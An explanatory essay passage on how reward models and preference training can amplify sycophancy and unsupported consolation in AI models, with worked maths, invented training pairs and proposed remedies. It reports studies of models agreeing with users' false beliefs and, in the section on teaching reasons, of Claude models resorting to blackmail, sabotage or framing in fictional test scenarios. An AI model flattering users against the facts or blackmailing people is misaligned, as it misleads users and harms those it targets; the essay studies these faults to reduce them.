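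They then trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases when the rules favoured the value and 36.9 percent when they favoured its opposite. The gap was 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing at the end. The rules for supportiveness produced the largest gap, 6 points. The researchers had chosen these values to produce an effect, so the result shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is. When they picked 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions.

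A developer who asks a judge to reward "support" should define it. Otherwise the judge may give its highest score to an assistant that tells a son who ignored his father's calls that he couldn't have known.

### How a mild preference becomes a near-constant habit

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in their endings, and choose the consoling ending 60 percent of the time. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that raters choose an answer depends on how much higher its reward is:

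P(consoling ending chosen) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−gap)

For a probability of 0.6, the gap between the two rewards is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.405.

Preference training then adjusts the model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In a common version, it maximises

average reward − w × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how much the trained model's probabilities for different answers differ from the starting model's, and w is the weight of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution to this problem to study agreement with false beliefs. It applies equally well to endings:

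new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ w)

With w at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a consoling ending by e^(0.405 ÷ 0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that consoled in half its answers before training would console in about 98 percent of them afterward. The table gives the results for other preferences and weights, also starting from 50 percent.

| Raters choosing the consoling ending | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 |
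|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the model ends up matching the raters. With a smaller weight, it exaggerates their preference, because consoling earns a slightly higher reward on every answer and the penalty for changing is small.

The result also depends on the starting rate. If a model consoled in 1 percent of its answers before this training, the rate would rise to about 37 percent, but a model that never consoled would not begin to. Preference training of this kind can therefore amplify a habit learned from the example answers but can't create one.

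By the same calculation, raters who take the facts into account could still produce a model that consoles almost regardless of them. Suppose they choose the consoling ending 70 percent of the time when there are grounds for hope and 60 percent when there aren't. With w at 0.1, the model would console in more than 99.9 percent of the first kind of case and 98 percent of the second. If the raters instead chose consolation only 40 percent of the time when there were no grounds for hope, the model would console in about 2 percent of those cases, and so would distinguish the two kinds of case more sharply than the raters did.

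These figures assume that the answers differ only in their endings and that raters have the same preference in every case of a given kind. They also assume that the reward model learns this preference exactly and that training continues to the optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions fully. For instance, a reward model might fail to distinguish consolation from politeness, and developers usually stop training well before the optimum.

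Experiments give stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score replies to factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, comparing 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies received a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others.

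But preference training barely changed the ELEPHANT scores of two of the three open models and raised the third's by only four points. The judge's rules in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment also moved their model by only a few points. A jump from 50 to 98 percent is mathematically possible under ideal conditions, but developers shouldn't expect it from every mild preference.

### Whether safety training adds to it

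Safety training could also encourage consolation. If raters mark down disturbing answers, a model may learn to add something soothing after disturbing material, or to leave that material out. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

Christian and colleagues found that reward models gave systematically low scores to words for some groups of people, including "Jews" and "Black people". They suspect this is a side effect of training against harmful content, perhaps because these words often appear in hateful messages. If this also happened with full answers, a reply about the murder of "the Jews of Kyiv" might score lower than one about "innocent people", and training would favour the vaguer wording, which would soften the account without adding any hope. But their main test used one-word answers to a cheerful question, so applying the finding to accounts of atrocity is a guess.

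Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more factual errors than the originals but refused harmful requests about as often, which suggests that warmth and safety are at least partly separate. To test the effect of safety training itself, a developer of an open model could train two copies that differ only in whether they receive the safety examples, then compare how the copies answer the matched cases.

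### One training example

A model may learn the habit from the example answers it is trained on, so the first remedy is to check them. A developer could read the last sentence of every answer about deaths, disasters and crimes, and rewrite those that offer hope the facts don't support. This takes fairly little work, but it won't remove habits that come from the base model, and new examples written by an AI model could bring the habit back.

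Preference training needs more careful examples. In an invented example, a user writing a page for a local history website gives an assistant notes on a 1908 fire in a shirt workshop. The owner had locked the stair door to stop workers leaving early, and 31 people died. Both answers in the training pair begin the same way: "The fire started on the second floor shortly before closing time. The owner had locked the stair door, and 31 workers died behind it."

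A second pair uses notes with a different outcome, in which the workers' families campaigned for a change in the law and won.

| What the notes report | Preferred ending | Rejected ending |
|---|---|---|
| The owner fled and the law stayed the same | "The owner left the city before the inquest, and no court ever tried anyone for the deaths." | "Yet their memory lives on, and reminds us all that every worker deserves to come home safely." |
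| The families won a ban on locked doors | "The next year, after the families campaigned for it, the city banned locked doors in all workshops." | "The city soon forgot the fire, and nothing that anyone did afterwards made any difference at all." |

All four endings are 17 words long. If the preferred answer stopped a sentence earlier, the model might learn only to write shorter answers.

The shared opening makes the lesson more precise. In direct preference optimisation, a common method that doesn't need a separate reward model, training increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of its ending given that opening. Because the opening is the same in both answers, it cancels out:

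log P(preferred) − log P(rejected) = log P(preferred ending | opening) − log P(rejected ending | opening)

In an ordinary preference pair, the chosen answer may be more accurate, better organised and more hopeful than the rejected one, so training rewards the hopefulness along with the other qualities. If the two answers differ only in their endings, training can reward only the difference between those endings.

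The second pair keeps the model from learning that every hopeful fact is wrong to include. Together, the two pairs teach it to check what happened after the fire. In a third pair, the plain sentence about the ban could be preferred to "Thanks to the ban, the 31 did not die in vain", which treats the new law as compensation for the deaths. If the user had asked for a speech to read at a memorial service, the sentence about every worker coming home safely could be the preferred ending, since the people there may well want to make that demand.

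A model trained this way not to end with hope may move the hope to the middle of the answer, or turn to euphemism and write that the workers "lost their lives". The training set therefore needs pairs that differ in their openings and wording as well as their endings. Labels that depend on the situation also take much longer to write than a vote, because someone has to read the notes and decide what they support, and informed people will still disagree about some endings.

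Shapira and colleagues propose a different correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. A developer could do the same for unsupported comfort. In the 60 percent example, a penalty of 0.405 would exactly cancel the raters' preference. This would stop the habit from growing but leave the model at its starting rate of 50 percent. The developer would also need a program that detects unsupported comfort reliably, because the model could learn to console in ways the program misses. Shapira and colleagues derived their correction mathematically but didn't test it in training.

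### Who should rate the answers, and when

A consoling answer may help most in the minute after someone reads it, which is usually when raters judge it. Shapira and colleagues note that public accounts of models becoming more sycophantic have attributed the change to putting too much weight on short-term approval. People asked again a month later might judge the same answer differently. For example, a son who ignored his father's calls might at first prefer a reply that excuses him, then wish it had encouraged him to tell his sister the truth.

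Collecting ratings later is slow and expensive, and many people won't reply. Those who found the chatbot's answer hurtful may be the least willing to. People who do reply may have forgotten what the chatbot said, or may credit it with a recovery that would have happened anyway. Developers could still use a few hundred delayed ratings to check whether the immediate ones are misleading, even if they can't collect enough to train a model.

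Raters with relevant experience might also choose differently. A historian is more likely than a casual reader to notice when an account of a massacre ends by describing resilience that nobody recorded. Someone who has lost a child knows how "time heals" sounds in the first week after the death. The differences between Bhattacharjee and colleagues' three collections give some reason to expect that different raters would produce different results, although the collections also differed in their questions and instructions.

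Historians and mourners would both be fallible judges. Historians may also avoid the details that ChatGPT omitted, and mourners differ from one another, since some found something good in a loss. Reading dozens of clumsy condolences could also hurt recently bereaved people, so it would be better to invite people who were bereaved some years ago and let them stop at any time.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes models more sycophantic when people rate replies to their own messages, because people tend to favour answers that match what they already believe. Someone who feels guilty about a death might therefore favour any reply that confirms the guilt. A developer could collect ratings from both the person who wrote the message and other bereaved people, and look closely at the replies where the ratings differ.

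### Teaching the reasons for restraint

Pairs of endings show a model what to do in particular cases, and a written principle with reasons might help it in cases the pairs don't cover. For example, a developer could write that an assistant should not add hope to an account that gives no grounds for it, because readers take an ending as a judgement on the whole account and outsiders have no right to say what someone else's suffering was good for.

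Some evidence that including reasons in training examples helps comes from work on a very different fault. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude misbehaving in fictional scenarios where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned openly about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

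Examples in which the assistant helped a user think through the user's own ethical dilemma worked even better. They improved behaviour in the blackmail scenarios as much as a set of closely matched scenarios 28 times larger, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check of its conduct. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude revised each reply against its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

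A similar set of examples about consolation could include a museum employee who asks whether a panel about a massacre should end with the survivors' resilience. The assistant would ask whether any survivors had described themselves that way, and explain why it matters who draws the lesson. It might recommend that ending if the museum had a survivor's own words to support it. A model that learned from such conversations might write a better account of the workshop fire, even though the fire appeared in none of them.

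That is a hope, though, because an assistant should never blackmail anyone, whereas it should often console people and needs to learn when to stop. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, since the examples that included them may have been better in other ways.

*Teaching Claude Why* gives a reason not to train on the matched cases themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. A model trained on hundreds of invented massacres might likewise pass a test about invented massacres but still tell widows that time heals. Developers should therefore keep the test cases out of training and also test the model on subjects that the training never covered.

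Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also drawing examples from skilled therapists, who can disagree with a client without becoming cold. Therapists' replies could show a model how to tell the cat's owner that an earlier visit would probably have helped. But some conventions of therapy, such as asking about feelings, would be out of place in an answer about Oradour. Nobody yet knows whether training on such examples would keep a model both warm and accurate.

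### Overcorrection

A developer who penalises comfort too broadly could end up with an assistant as cold as the replies that passed ELEPHANT's measures in *FIGS*. An assistant that answers "My brother died on Tuesday" with a paragraph on the legal steps after a death avoids false comfort, but it also fails to acknowledge the death.

The cold models in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment stayed accurate, but coldness doesn't guarantee honesty. Of the 20 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained to suppress a value, 19 inappropriately agreed less often than a model trained with neutral rules. The exception was the model trained to suppress empathy. That exception could be chance, but it fits the distinction between feeling for a person and changing the account of what happened to them.

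An assistant might also learn to make a show of seriousness. It could open every answer about an atrocity with "There are no words for what happened here" and then describe the event in 400 words. It could tell a mourner, who already feels the loss, that "we must sit with the full weight of this loss". These sentences don't make the harm seem better, so a count of hopeful endings would miss them. But they add no facts, and they draw attention to how seriously the assistant is taking the subject. The student who asked about Oradour would learn no more from them than from the line about the human spirit.

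The most likely overcorrection is a new stock ending, such as "There is no lesson here, and no comfort." It may seem honest the first time someone reads it. Raters told to avoid consolation might choose it over a plain fact 55 percent of the time, and under the same assumptions as before, training with a weight of 0.1 could raise its share of answers from 50 to 88 percent. It would be as automatic as the ending about resilience it replaced, and sometimes as false, since the families who won the ban on locked doors did draw a lesson from the fire.

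Developers could look for new stock endings by collecting the last sentences of several thousand answers about different events and checking whether each would fit other events equally well. For example, "There is no lesson here" would fit Oradour, Babyn Yar and the workshop fire, while "The owner left the city before the inquest" fits only the fire.
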